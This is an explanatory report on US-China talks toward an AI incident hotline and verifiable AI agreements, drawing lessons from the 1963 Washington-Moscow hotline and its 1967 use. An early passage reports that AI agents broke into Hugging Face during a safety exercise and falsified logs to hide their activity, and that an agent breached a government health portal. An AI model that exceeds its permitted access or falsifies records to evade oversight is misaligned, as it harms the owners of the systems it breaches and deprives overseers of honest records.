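# Leader-level hotlines and trustless agreements on advanced AI

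## Why leaders are being asked to talk about AI, and what they have agreed

A leader-level hotline on artificial intelligence (AI) is a permanent, secure line that two heads of government, or their immediate staffs, could use to warn and question each other when an AI system causes a crisis or seems about to. A trustless agreement on AI is one that each government can rely on without trusting the other, because each would detect a violation in time to respond. Proposals for both mostly concern the United States and China, whose companies build most of the world's strongest AI systems. By late November 2026 the two governments had neither a hotline nor a trustless agreement, but they had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. Their presidents had also discussed AI at three meetings in one year.

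### What the proposals are for

Governments worry most about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A frontier model can write software and answer scientific questions. With tools such as a web browser, it can also carry out long tasks with little supervision, and engineers then call it an agent.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Ten thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second would supply about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a hundred days at full speed. Diplomats care about training compute because it requires hardware that outsiders can detect. Ten thousand chips fill a building and draw a great deal of power, while an algorithm can't be seen from outside a laboratory. Many schemes for checking an agreement therefore start from compute.

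Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. Smaller failures have already happened. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reports that nearly 700 agents running on models from the US company OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Events like these are AI incidents, in which an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm through malfunction, unintended action or deliberate use. Whether the Hugging Face break-in was also a loss of control depends on whether OpenAI could have halted the agents once it noticed them.

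Suppose the same agents had broken into a Chinese power company. Officials in Beijing would see an intrusion coming from American servers, and in the first hours such an accident looks much like an attack. Shortly before the May 2026 summit, Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, warned that one side could misread a malfunctioning AI system as a deliberate attack. Her view appears in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter's survey of Chinese opinion. She thinks a sweeping framework for cooperation is unrealistic and asks for narrower measures, including a way to communicate about AI incidents.

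An emergency line lets a government whose company has lost control of an AI system say so early, and lets the other government ask questions before it retaliates. But a state that had attacked deliberately would also call it an accident, so a warning helps only as far as the other government believes it.

Leaders are also being asked for commitments that each side can check, such as a limit on how much compute a developer may use. Most promises between leaders are declaratory commitments, which are made publicly but include no means of checking whether anyone keeps them. Verification is the collection and assessment of evidence about whether a commitment is being kept. It matters between rivals because a leader who fears losing the lead, or the chance to take it, has little reason to hold back because of a promise alone. According to VOA, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations,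 a former National Security Council official, argues that the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, and that this complicates any talks on cooperation.

Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, another of the experts in the newsletter's survey, describes the same trap from the Chinese side. She argues that the harder each country seeks security through technological advantage, the less secure both may become, unless they adopt shared guardrails. She adds that China would not accept rules for assessing risk that the United States had written alone.

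Governments give up much less by agreeing to an emergency line than to a verified limit, because the line doesn't require them to slow any project. This is probably a major reason the 2026 agreements contain a modest version of the line but no verified limit.

### Summits, dialogues, channels and hotlines

Press reports use "hotline" for almost any arrangement between governments. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) mentions that some people have likened the channel agreed in September to the Cold War "red telephone". Nothing in the published terms supports the comparison, because neither government has said that the channel will reach its leader.

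| Form | Who speaks | When | With what authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit | The two heads of government, with ministers beside them | On a date arranged weeks or months ahead | They can commit their governments politically, but ministries still have to carry out the result |
| Standing dialogue | Ministers or officials whom each side names | At regular scheduled meetings | They exchange views and draft texts, and refer large decisions upwards |
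| Incident channel | Named officials | When an event of a defined kind occurs | They notify the other side and may answer its questions; the message need not reach the leader |
| Hotline | The heads of government or their immediate staffs | At any hour, in a crisis | They can order their own forces and agencies to act or to hold back |

A president who picks up a hotline needs to know what has happened, and much of that information would have to come from the technical officials who staff an incident channel. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that if an incident affected nuclear command and control, or infrastructure of similar importance, communication should quickly reach both leaders. For a lesser event, a call between officials may be enough.

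### The talks from 2023 to the summer of 2026

President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed to government talks on AI when they met at Woodside, California, in November 2023. Delegations met in Geneva in May 2024, and no second session followed. Rush Doshi, who led the negotiations on the American side, attributes the thin results to Beijing's decision to send its foreign ministry instead of a technical agency, according to The Decoder's *The US and China are considering formal talks on AI*. His explanation blames the other side, but it is plausible, since diplomats can trade positions on AI but can hardly compare methods for testing a model.

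Biden and Xi agreed in Lima in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should decide on the use of nuclear weapons. The formal talks did not resume. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* puts the freeze at two years, starting from the Geneva meeting.

After President Donald Trump's visit to Beijing on 13–15 May 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, but did not say what it would cover. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, an analysis by a Washington think tank, pointed out that the announcement also gave no time frame and that the United States had issued no similar statement. Before the trip, according to The Decoder's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, the governments were considering regular meetings on unexpected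 behaviour in AI models, autonomous weapons, and attacks by non-state actors using open-source tools. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led for Washington, and Beijing had so far involved a vice finance minister, Liao Min.

Bessent, who spoke about it more freely, named talks on "AI protocols" as one of the meeting's three most important achievements. He said their aim was to keep powerful models from non-state actors, which is a narrower purpose than the list the Journal had reported. He also said talks could begin within four to eight weeks.

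The AI talks began on Sunday 20 September, when Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer in New York for economic and trade talks. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua, covers AI in a single sentence at the end. On 24 September, a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry called the exchange the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

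The trade negotiators were therefore already in charge of the dialogue before the presidents announced it. This only partly addresses Doshi's complaint. A vice-premier and a treasury secretary have more influence at home than the diplomats of 2024 did, but they are no closer to the engineering work, and the public accounts name no technical agency on either side.

### The September 2026 agreement

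Xi's three-day visit to Washington ended on Friday 25 September. Before the visit, Trump wrote that "Super Intelligence (SI)", his administration's name for AI, would be a big topic. He added that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same. At the White House, Xi called for AI to always remain under human control. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports both remarks, which are hard to reconcile with a single shared position.

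The White House published its account in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), shortly before midnight on 25 September. The Chinese foreign ministry published its own account on 26 September, as part of an eight-point consensus. There is no sign of a joint text signed by both governments, so readers have to compare the two summaries to work out what was agreed.

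The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American passage. The two countries "established" a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", and the "next exchange will occur by November 2026". They also "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The White House thus described the dialogue as already existing, which fits the session in New York, and the channel as something still to be set up.

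The Chinese account matches in substance. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* lists a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, a further round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The one-page Chinese statement was light on details, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. The ministry also announced in the statement that the two governments would sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. This memorandum is separate from the AI channel, which trade officials negotiated, and neither side has explained which route a warning would take if a military AI system were at fault.

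The clearest difference is in what each side calls the technology. The White House said that the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" for what The Tribune's *US, China agree on favourable tariff for $30 bn non-sensitive goods* (2026) paraphrases as "applicable technologies". The Korea Times reports that Trump wanted the change because he thinks the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake". The Chinese foreign ministry kept writing "artificial intelligence". When asked, it said that it attached importance to the American position and "respects the US side's wording", but it did not adopt the term.

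The difference could affect which incidents are reported. Researchers generally use "superintelligence" (SI) for a system that far exceeds humans at nearly everything, and under that definition a channel for SI incidents would not have covered the Hugging Face break-in or anything like it. The Trump administration uses the term for AI in general, so the two texts most likely cover the same events. But nobody has published a list of the applicable technologies, and an official who wanted to avoid reporting an embarrassing failure could argue that the system involved was not SI.

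On 28 September, the Chinese commerce ministry clarified that the "by November" deadline meant "before the end of November", according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The ministry also confirmed that He and Bessent would lead the dialogue and that they had held the first session.

On the same day, a reporter suggested to the foreign ministry's spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, that the new mechanism looked more like Washington's idea than Beijing's. China had long argued for broad, multilateral rules, including ethical guidelines, while the United States preferred to deal only with safety and with warnings between particular parties. Guo did not dispute the suggestion. He answered that the United Nations should remain the main channel for governing AI and that China was also willing to keep in touch with the United States through the intergovernmental dialogue,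 according to etnet's *《中美關係》中國外交部：願同美方通過人工智能政府間對話等渠道保持溝通*. China seems to have settled for much less than its own programme. McGuire thinks the summit's limited results may already be close to the most the relationship can bear.

Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, is more hopeful in the Associated Press report. He reads the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management as an attempt to make stability outlast the warmth between the two leaders. That may be right, but the AI dialogue is part of a trade negotiation, held under a truce that the two sides had just extended by only two months. If the trade talks collapse, the AI talks could end too.

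### What neither government has published

The channel has no public list of incidents that would trigger its use. Berkowitz wrote after the summit that it was unclear what kinds of incident would justify using it, or what kinds of notification each side would give. The channel also has no public staff, and neither the White House fact sheet nor the Chinese statement, as the press reported them, names an office to run it. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA that the work would probably need dedicated technical staff, whom governments could place in existing AI safety institutions or new regulators.

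The channel has no starting date. In a speech on 10 November, more than six weeks after the summit, Bessent still described it as something the two sides had agreed to establish, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

The largest gap is in what happens after an alert. The governments have not said whether the recipient of a warning must answer, or how fast. They also have not said whether the sender must name the company involved, hand over technical records or report back once the danger has passed. A government might reasonably hesitate to describe a flaw in its best model to a rival that could exploit it, and Triolo expects that whether the channel lasts will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

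He also says that both countries would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents, because the companies usually learn of an incident before any ministry does. Only then could the two governments settle on a threshold for telling each other. Without such reporting, a working line between Washington and Beijing could go unused in a real emergency because neither government knew about it.

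### Shenzhen, and the meeting due in November

In his speech of 10 November, Bessent raised expectations for the next summit, in Shenzhen. He said it would advance the dialogue, which was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release. Outside experts suggested more modest goals. Sam Bresnick, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told VOA that the most realistic goal was to begin a conversation about how each country sees the risks.

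Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside the annual summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Xi called for closer communication and coordination to address the safety risks of AI and repeated that it must stay under human control, according to Global Times (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Bessent told CNBC the presidents had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions.

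The following day, at the White House, Trump announced that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". This was a real change of tone from September, when he was reluctant to add any because he thought they could make the United States lose its lead. But KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), a report from the US network NPR, says the announcement did not include any details of what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply.

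It is unclear whether the exchange due by the end of November took place as a separate meeting. The Korea Times had taken the White House's phrase to mean the presidents' own meeting in Shenzhen, while VOA expected a round of talks during or around the summit. The presidents did discuss AI, but the accounts of Shenzhen from Global Times, Rediff and KJZZ mention no separate session, and it remains unconfirmed whether He and Bessent convened the dialogue a second time. Officials may have met without announcing it, and as of 21 November they still had nine days left.

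Trump and Xi expect to hold their fourth meeting of 2026 in December, at the G20 summit of large economies at Trump's golf club in Miami. They will presumably discuss the guardrails there, but an opening date for the incident channel and a named office at each end would be a more telling result.

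## How a hotline works: the line between Washington and Moscow

The United States and the Soviet Union opened the first leader-level hotline in August 1963, and advocates of an AI hotline usually start from that example. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, recommends that Washington and Beijing use it as a model, along with a 1971 agreement on reporting nuclear accidents. The 1963 line also has the best public record of any leader-level hotline. American archivists have released most of the messages the two leaders exchanged in its first real crisis, with notes of when operators sent each one and when translators finished it.

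### Why the two governments built it

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and President John F. Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had to negotiate largely by letter. The Soviet embassy in Washington sent its telegrams through Western Union, which dispatched a messenger to collect them. The ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, later recalled that his staff could only pray the messenger would not stop on the way to chat with a girl (quoted in Ruhl). Messages to Washington were also slow. *In Case of Emergency* (Maranzani 2013) reports that American officials needed more than 12 hours to process one message from Khrushchev. A second, harsher message arrived before they had answered it, and Kennedy's advisers had to guess which of the two represented Soviet policy. Khrushchev finally had Radio Moscow broadcast his acceptance of a settlement,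 because no diplomatic channel was as fast.

Miller (2020), in *Nuclear Hotlines*, calls the governments' inability to communicate during the Cuban missile crisis a glaring deficiency, and credits the peaceful outcome to deft handling and luck. A faster line would have solved only part of the problem. For instance, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft without an order from Moscow, which no message between leaders could have prevented. But slow communication was probably the easiest fault to fix. Diplomats signed the hotline agreement in Geneva on 20 June 1963, less than eight months after the crisis.

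### The machinery

The *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), a short agreement that the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) keeps online, required each government to keep its end of the line working continuously and deliver any message promptly to its head of government. It did not require either government to answer a message or to use the line at all. An annex covered the equipment in some detail, including spare parts, and required each government to designate an agency to run its end. The US-China incident channel of 2026 has no comparable published text.

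The line carried only written text, unlike the "red telephone" of films. Operators typed the messages on teleprinters, machines that send typed characters over a wire. Speech is easier to mishear, and a leader who is reading can show the exact words to his advisers and think before he answers. Each leader wrote in his own language and the receiving side translated, so each government gave the other four sets of teleprinters. A Soviet machine with a Cyrillic keyboard reached the Pentagon on 26 August 1963, according to a press caption reproduced by the Crypto Museum, an online museum of cipher equipment.

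The main circuit ran from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow, and a radio circuit through Tangier served as a back-up. Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)* describes both as full-time duplex circuits, meaning that each side could send and receive at the same time. The back-up proved necessary when a bulldozer operator cut the cable near Copenhagen and when a Finnish farmer ploughed it up.

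The governments wanted to keep outsiders from reading their messages, but neither wanted to show the other how its secret ciphers worked. They therefore encrypted the messages with keying tapes, which were rolls of paper tape punched with random characters. A teleprinter represents each letter as five holes or blanks, which can be written as ones and zeros. The encoding machine compares the letter with the next character on the keying tape and sends a 1 where they differ and a 0 where they match. For example, the letter A is 11000, so if the key character is 01101, the machine sends 10101. A machine in the other capital, running a copy of the same tape, compares 10101 with the same key character and recovers 11000.

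If the key is random, is as long as the message, and is never reused, an eavesdropper who intercepts 10101 learns nothing about the letter sent, because any letter could have produced it. The secrecy depends entirely on the tape, so the machine can be an ordinary commercial product that reveals nothing about either side's codes. The United States sold the Soviet Union four sets. Each government made the tapes for its own outgoing messages and delivered copies through the other's embassy. Soviet officials, for example, handed theirs to the American embassy in Moscow.

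Operators tested the line every hour, usually with passages from literature or reference books that nobody could mistake for a political hint. The tests kept the staff in practice and revealed any broken cable before the line was needed in a crisis. According to *Hot Line*, a page on a website about the Liberty incident in the 1967 war, the leaders used the line only for New Year's greetings until June of that year.

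Both governments have kept improving the equipment. In 1971 they agreed to add satellite circuits, which FAS says were expected to be more reliable than the original arrangements. The annex to that agreement kept the old circuits in service until the satellites were working and both sides agreed to drop them. In 1984 they agreed to add fax machines, which were faster than teleprinters and could also send maps and charts, according to the Aerospace Corporation's *Agreement Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*. Since 2008 the two sides have used secure email.

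### June 1967, message by message

Israel attacked Egyptian airfields at about 2 a.m. on 5 June 1967 (all times here are Washington time). The Soviet Union armed Egypt and Syria, while the United States was friendly to Israel. Both superpowers had warships in the Mediterranean, and each had reason to wonder whether the other was about to join the war.

At 7:47 a.m. the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, asked over the hotline whether President Lyndon Johnson was "standing by the machine". The State Department's *Editorial Note* records this as the first substantive message since the line had opened almost four years earlier. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara telephoned Johnson to say that the line was operating and that Kosygin was "allegedly" at the other end, but that he didn't know what the Soviets would want. The call appears in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration*,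 a reprint of State Department documents. McNamara also told Johnson that the White House already had a connection, which casts doubt on the story, repeated in *The Liberty Incident*, that he had the line extended there from the Pentagon that morning.

Kosygin wrote that the great powers had a duty to stop the fighting and asked Johnson to use his influence with Israel. White House staff first sent a copy of a telegram that Secretary of State Dean Rusk had already addressed to the Soviet foreign minister. The American operators had asked their Moscow colleagues how to address the premier, so the copy went to "Comrade Kosygin". Dobrynin, who was at the Moscow end, later said that the Soviets had wondered whether Johnson was making fun of them. In *Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin*, Johnson (1967) then agreed that the great powers had this duty and promised to exercise all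 his influence. His answer arrived at 8:59, which was 72 minutes after Kosygin's message left Moscow.

Early on 6 June, Kosygin asked for a ceasefire and a withdrawal of troops behind the armistice lines. Johnson replied almost five hours later, at 10:21, and urged him to support an American draft resolution in the UN Security Council that included both. He also complained that Egypt was accusing American carrier aircraft of taking part in the Israeli attacks. Soviet ships had been shadowing the carriers for days, and Johnson told Kosygin that he could correct the Egyptian government, "since you know where our carriers are."

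Kosygin didn't answer for about eight hours. Meanwhile, the Soviet ambassador to the UN, Nikolai Fedorenko, accepted a simple ceasefire with no mention of withdrawal. Johnson quickly confirmed that version over the hotline that evening. Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador to Moscow, who sat in on the White House meetings, thought Washington would probably have accepted withdrawal as well. The Soviet government lost the terms it wanted because it was slow to coordinate with its own ambassador, and the hotline didn't help with that.

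The two governments exchanged messages again on 7 June. The episode that supporters of hotlines cite most began on the morning of 8 June, when Israeli aircraft and torpedo boats attacked the American naval vessel USS Liberty off the Sinai coast. American commanders did not at first know who was responsible, and the Sixth Fleet ordered armed aircraft to the scene. Anyone watching from Egypt or from a Soviet ship would have seen American warplanes heading towards the Egyptian coast, just as Cairo had been alleging.

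Johnson wrote to Kosygin at 11:17 that Israeli forces had apparently torpedoed the ship in error and that aircraft were on their way for the "sole purpose" of investigating. He asked Kosygin to inform the proper parties. Kosygin replied at 12:20 that he had passed the message to Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser. Johnson's adviser Walt Rostow commented that afternoon that the governments had created the link partly for such cases. Thompson later called it a very successful use of the line and said it had made a big impression on the Russians. Both comments are in the Jewish Virtual Library's reprint.

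The same documents also show limits to this success. At 9:39 the fleet's commander had authorised the pilots to use force, "including destruction as necessary", so investigation was not quite their sole purpose. He recalled the aircraft at 10:40, more than half an hour before Johnson's message left Washington. The message was therefore incomplete and partly out of date, and a State Department official, Foy Kohler, had already given the Soviet embassy much the same explanation by telephone at 10:15. The hotline's contribution was to deliver the explanation to Kosygin himself, in Johnson's name, within minutes.

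The most dangerous exchange came on 10 June, when Israeli troops were advancing in Syria. At 8:48 a.m. Kosygin warned that unless Israel stopped within hours, the Soviet Union would take "necessary actions", including military ones, which could lead to a clash with the United States. Because Kosygin had written in his own language, Thompson was able to check the Russian text to make sure that it included the word "military".

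Johnson answered at 9:39 that Israel had promised a ceasefire and that he believed the firing had stopped. Kosygin wrote back within five minutes that this was wrong and that Israel was driving towards Damascus. The Americans had no contact with the Syrian government, so Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, tried to find out more through friendly countries that still had diplomats in Damascus. The people in the room thought Kosygin was probably right about the advance, but Johnson passed on Israel's "categorical assurances" that there was none and asked Kosygin to restrain the Syrians. The tension broke when the White House learned from the televised proceedings of the Security Council that Israel had announced it regarded the ceasefire as in effect. At 11:58 Johnson told Kosygin that the fighting seemed to be ending.

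While Johnson was out of the room that morning, McNamara suggested turning the Sixth Fleet towards the eastern Mediterranean. Helms pointed out that Soviet submarines would report the movement to Moscow at once. Johnson approved the move when he returned, and his written replies stayed mild.

Later uses are harder to trace. Histories of the line usually count the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973 among them, although the most alarming Soviet letter of that crisis reached Washington through Dobrynin. In December 1979 President Jimmy Carter used the hotline to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

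### How a message could prevent a war

The argument that a hotline prevents war holds only if the danger comes from a misunderstanding, the correction arrives before anyone acts on the misunderstanding, and the leader who receives the correction has a reason to believe it.

Misunderstanding causes some crises. Miller describes hotlines as firebreaks between accident, miscalculation or miscommunication and nuclear war, which fits the flight towards the Liberty well but not the quarrel over Syria. Kosygin had understood what the Israeli army was doing, perhaps better than Johnson had, and he objected to it. The hotline carried a threat that day. It let the two men bargain quickly, which is useful but different from correcting a mistake. If a leader has decided that war would serve him, there may be no misunderstanding for a hotline to clear up.

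The archives show fairly exactly how fast the hotline worked. The table lists nine of Kosygin's messages, with times from the Jewish Virtual Library's reprint and the notes to the State Department's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967*.

| Kosygin's message | Sent from Moscow | Reached Johnson | Next American step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 June, on stopping the war | 7:47 a.m. | 8:15 a.m. | Johnson's reply, 8:57 a.m. |
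| 6 June, on ceasefire and withdrawal | 5:34 a.m. | 5:50 a.m. | Reply, 10:21 a.m. |
| 6 June, evening | 6:07 p.m. | 6:15 p.m. | Reply, 8:23 p.m. |
| 7 June | 8:18 a.m. | 8:34 a.m. | Reply, 11:18 a.m. |
| 8 June, on Israeli withdrawal | 9:48 a.m. | 10:31 a.m. | Message on the Liberty, 11:17 a.m.; reply on the ceasefire, 12:01 p.m. |
| 8 June, on the Liberty | 12:20 p.m. | 12:30 p.m. | Kohler thanks the Soviet embassy by telephone, 12:45 p.m. |
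| 10 June, threat of military action | 8:48 a.m. | 9:05 a.m. | Reply, 9:39 a.m. |
| 10 June, on the advance in Syria | 9:44 a.m. | 10:05 a.m. | Reply, 10:58 a.m. |
| 10 June, on the fighting at Kuneitra | 11:31 a.m. | 11:43 a.m. | Reply, 11:58 a.m. |

The messages took between 8 and 43 minutes to reach Johnson, including a first translation, with a median of 16 minutes. This was much faster than in 1962. Most of the remaining delay came from people deciding what to write, which faster equipment would have done little to shorten. McGeorge Bundy, who helped manage the crisis, remembered the meetings as frenetic, with one redraft after another.

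That pace suits a crisis in which armies and fleets take hours to move, but it is much too slow for a missile that crosses from one country to the other in about half an hour. Ruhl imagines AI incidents in which two governments have only minutes to work together. A hotline that worked at its 1967 pace would probably be too slow for them, unless officials had drafted and cleared the first messages in advance.

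### Why a leader might believe it

Belief is the weakest part of the argument. The political scientist James Fearon explained the difficulty in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), which asks why states fight when war harms both sides. Suppose two states dispute something worth 1. State A would win a war with probability *p*, and the war would do damage worth *a* to A and *b* to B. Fighting is worth *p* − *a* to A and 1 − *p* − *b* to B, so any deal that gives A a share between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b* leaves both better off than fighting. If *p* is 0.6 and the damage to each side is 0.1, any share between 0.5 and 0.7 is better for both than war.

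One reason states may still miss such a deal is private information. A knows more than B about its own weapons and willingness to suffer. Suppose A's true chance of winning is 0.8, so that fighting is worth 0.7 to it. If B believes the chance is 0.6 and offers a share of 0.55, A will fight. Telling B the truth wouldn't solve this, because a weaker A would also claim a chance of 0.8 to get a better offer. B knows this, so it learns nothing from the claim. A hotline can deliver the claim in 16 minutes instead of 12 hours, but it doesn't make the claim more believable.

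Fearon also describes commitment problems, in which each side knows the facts but cannot trust the other to keep a bargain later. A message can't solve these problems.

The same reasoning applies to a leader who says that an attack was an accident. Suppose the receiver thinks that an accident and a deliberate attack are equally likely. If every deliberate attacker would also call it an accident, the message leaves the probability of an accident at 50 per cent. If only one deliberate attacker in five would risk the lie, because the victim would soon find it out, the message raises that probability to about 83 per cent. The numbers are invented, but in general the message is stronger evidence of an accident when fewer deliberate attackers would send it.

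Talk alone can therefore be informative when lying is unattractive, as it usually is if the other side can check. Kosygin did not need to trust Johnson's remark about the carriers, for example, because the Soviets could check it from their ships. They could also have watched what the aircraft near the Liberty did next, and an attack on Egypt would have exposed the message as false within the hour.

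Talk can also be informative when both sides want the same outcome. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road have no reason to lie about which way they will swerve. In 1967 neither superpower wanted to fight the other, so each had some reason to be honest about movements that could start a war by mistake. They did not share an interest in where Israel's troops would stop, and they argued about the facts on that issue.

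Reputation also helps a little. On 10 June Under Secretary of State Nicholas Katzenbach told Israel's ambassador that Washington had passed Israel's assurance to the Soviets, and that American credibility with them would suffer if it turned out to be false. A leader who expects to need the line again has a reason not to lose credibility by lying, though that reason weakens when the stakes are high enough.

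When a message is not enough, leaders can add an action that a bluffer would hesitate to take. Moving the Sixth Fleet was more convincing to Moscow than a polite message because it carried a risk for the United States. The order was cautious. The Joint Chiefs of Staff told the carriers to sail at moderate speed, limited how far they could go, and forbade anyone to tell the press why they had moved.

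Afghanistan was the opposite case. Leonid Brezhnev, then the Soviet leader, answered Carter's protest by claiming that the Afghan government had invited Soviet troops in. Brezhnev gave up nothing by making this claim, and it suited his interests. The hotline delivered his message perfectly, but Carter said publicly that the claim was untrue.

### Knowing who is at the other end

Leaders need to know who sent a message before they can ask whether it is true. The Soviets worried about this in 1967. According to Thompson, they made quite a point of having Johnson physically present before they would begin, and asked more than once when he would be there. The teleprinter could not show them whether he was. A readable message proved only that the sender had the right key tape and access to the circuit, and anything more depended on the staff in the room.

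Someone can alter an encrypted message without being able to read all of it. An intruder on the 1963 cable who guessed a word in a message could in principle have replaced it with another of the same length, even without the key tape, because changing a hole in the coded text changes the same hole in the decoded text. Modern systems add a digital signature, a value computed from the message and a secret key. If anyone alters a single character of the message, the signature no longer matches.

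Leaders who speak by telephone or video have traditionally relied on recognising each other, but software can now imitate a voice or a face well enough to fool them. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about 25 million dollars after a video meeting in which the colleagues on the screen were deepfakes. Governments have better security than most companies, but a familiar face on a screen is still weak evidence of who is calling. A leader should trust a call only if it arrives on a line that both governments have secured with keys exchanged beforehand.

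This gives text a new advantage, since a written message never depended on a voice or a face. But a signature shows only which device sent a message, not whether the president, an aide or a captor was using the device. Forged video, such as a fake recording of a general announcing a strike, can also start a crisis outside the line. The hotline would then be the obvious place to ask whether the recording is real, but the government asking would still have only the other government's word.

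CATALINK, a design from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, is the best-known attempt to rebuild the hotline for these conditions. Leaders would exchange short encrypted messages on a simple, dedicated device. The device would connect to a mesh network, in which each station can relay messages for the others, so messages can take another route when an attack destroys cables or satellites. The system would serve many governments instead of a single pair, and its technology would be open source so that each government could inspect the design for hidden weaknesses before relying on it. The keying tapes of 1963 solved a similar problem by letting the Soviet Union use encoding machines supplied by the United States without having to trust an American cipher.

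CATALINK mainly addresses whether a message arrives and whether it is genuine. It can't ensure that a genuine message is true. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, an article by three members of the institute's staff (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), emphasizes practice instead, as its title indicates. That emphasis seems right, because officials who have exchanged many checkable messages in quiet times have at least some basis for judging one that comes in an emergency.

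### Why the record cannot prove that hotlines work

Ruhl, who supports hotlines, concedes that their effectiveness is hard to assess. Governments keep most crisis messages classified, so the public sees only the few cases that one side has chosen to release. The 1967 file is unusually complete, with 20 messages in six days, but it is an American file. The statement that the Liberty message impressed the Russians comes from Thompson's recollections, given from a hospital bed in November 1968.

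Crises between nuclear powers are also rare, and nobody can rerun one without the hotline. On 8 June the Soviet embassy had already heard about the aircraft by telephone, and that call alone might have kept the Soviet government calm. It is just as hard to say what ended the fighting on 10 June. The American ambassador in Tel Aviv reported that Israel had decided it needed a ceasefire before he received Washington's latest and sternest instructions. He mentioned the mood at the UN, American anxiety and Israel's overextended position in Syria. Kosygin's threat had fed the American anxiety, so the hotline may have helped, but it was one influence among several.

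The Berlin crisis of 1961 and the Cuban crisis both ended without a war before Washington and Moscow had a hotline, so a comparison with earlier years does not settle the matter either.

*The Origins, Use and Development of Hot Line Diplomacy*, a paper from the Clingendael institute in the Netherlands, argues that since 1962 governments have increasingly valued hotlines for prestige rather than for their use in crises. One of its examples is Britain's attempt to join the original Soviet-American arrangement. A leader who wants to appear equal to a superpower benefits from having a line even if nobody uses it. This is a good reason not to count hotlines as evidence of safety, although a line sought for prestige can still carry a message.

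Miller admits that governments can use a hotline to deliver threats, as Kosygin did, but still thinks it is an insurance policy worth having. His case doesn't depend on proof that hotlines work, because the 1963 line required only two circuits, some teleprinters and people to watch them around the clock, so even a very small reduction in the risk of nuclear war would have justified the expense.

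## Why calls between Washington and Beijing have gone unanswered

The United States and China have had a telephone line between their presidents since 1998 and another between their defence ministries since 2008. American officials complain that Beijing doesn't answer. Kurt Campbell, who coordinated Asia policy in the Biden White House, said in 2021 that the couple of times Washington had used a hotline, it had rung for hours in an empty room. The public record is more mixed, since Chinese officials have taken some calls, put off others for days, and refused at least one with a published explanation. A new line for AI would connect the same two governments, so its designers need to know why earlier calls failed.

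### The lines that already exist

The two governments agreed on the presidential line in the spring of 1998. It faced an early test in May 1999, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, killing three people. Washington said it had picked the target by mistake. President Bill Clinton tried to telephone President Jiang Zemin to apologise, but Jiang did not take the call until 14 May, about a week after the bombing.

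The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which the two defence ministers signed in January 1998, set up meetings but no hotline. Generals and admirals meet annually, and working groups meet separately. They review encounters between the two countries' ships and aircraft and discuss how to avoid collisions. Diplomats call this a confidence-building measure because it reduces misunderstanding without limiting what either side may build. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) puts the AI channel agreed in September in the same category because it has no enforcement or verification.

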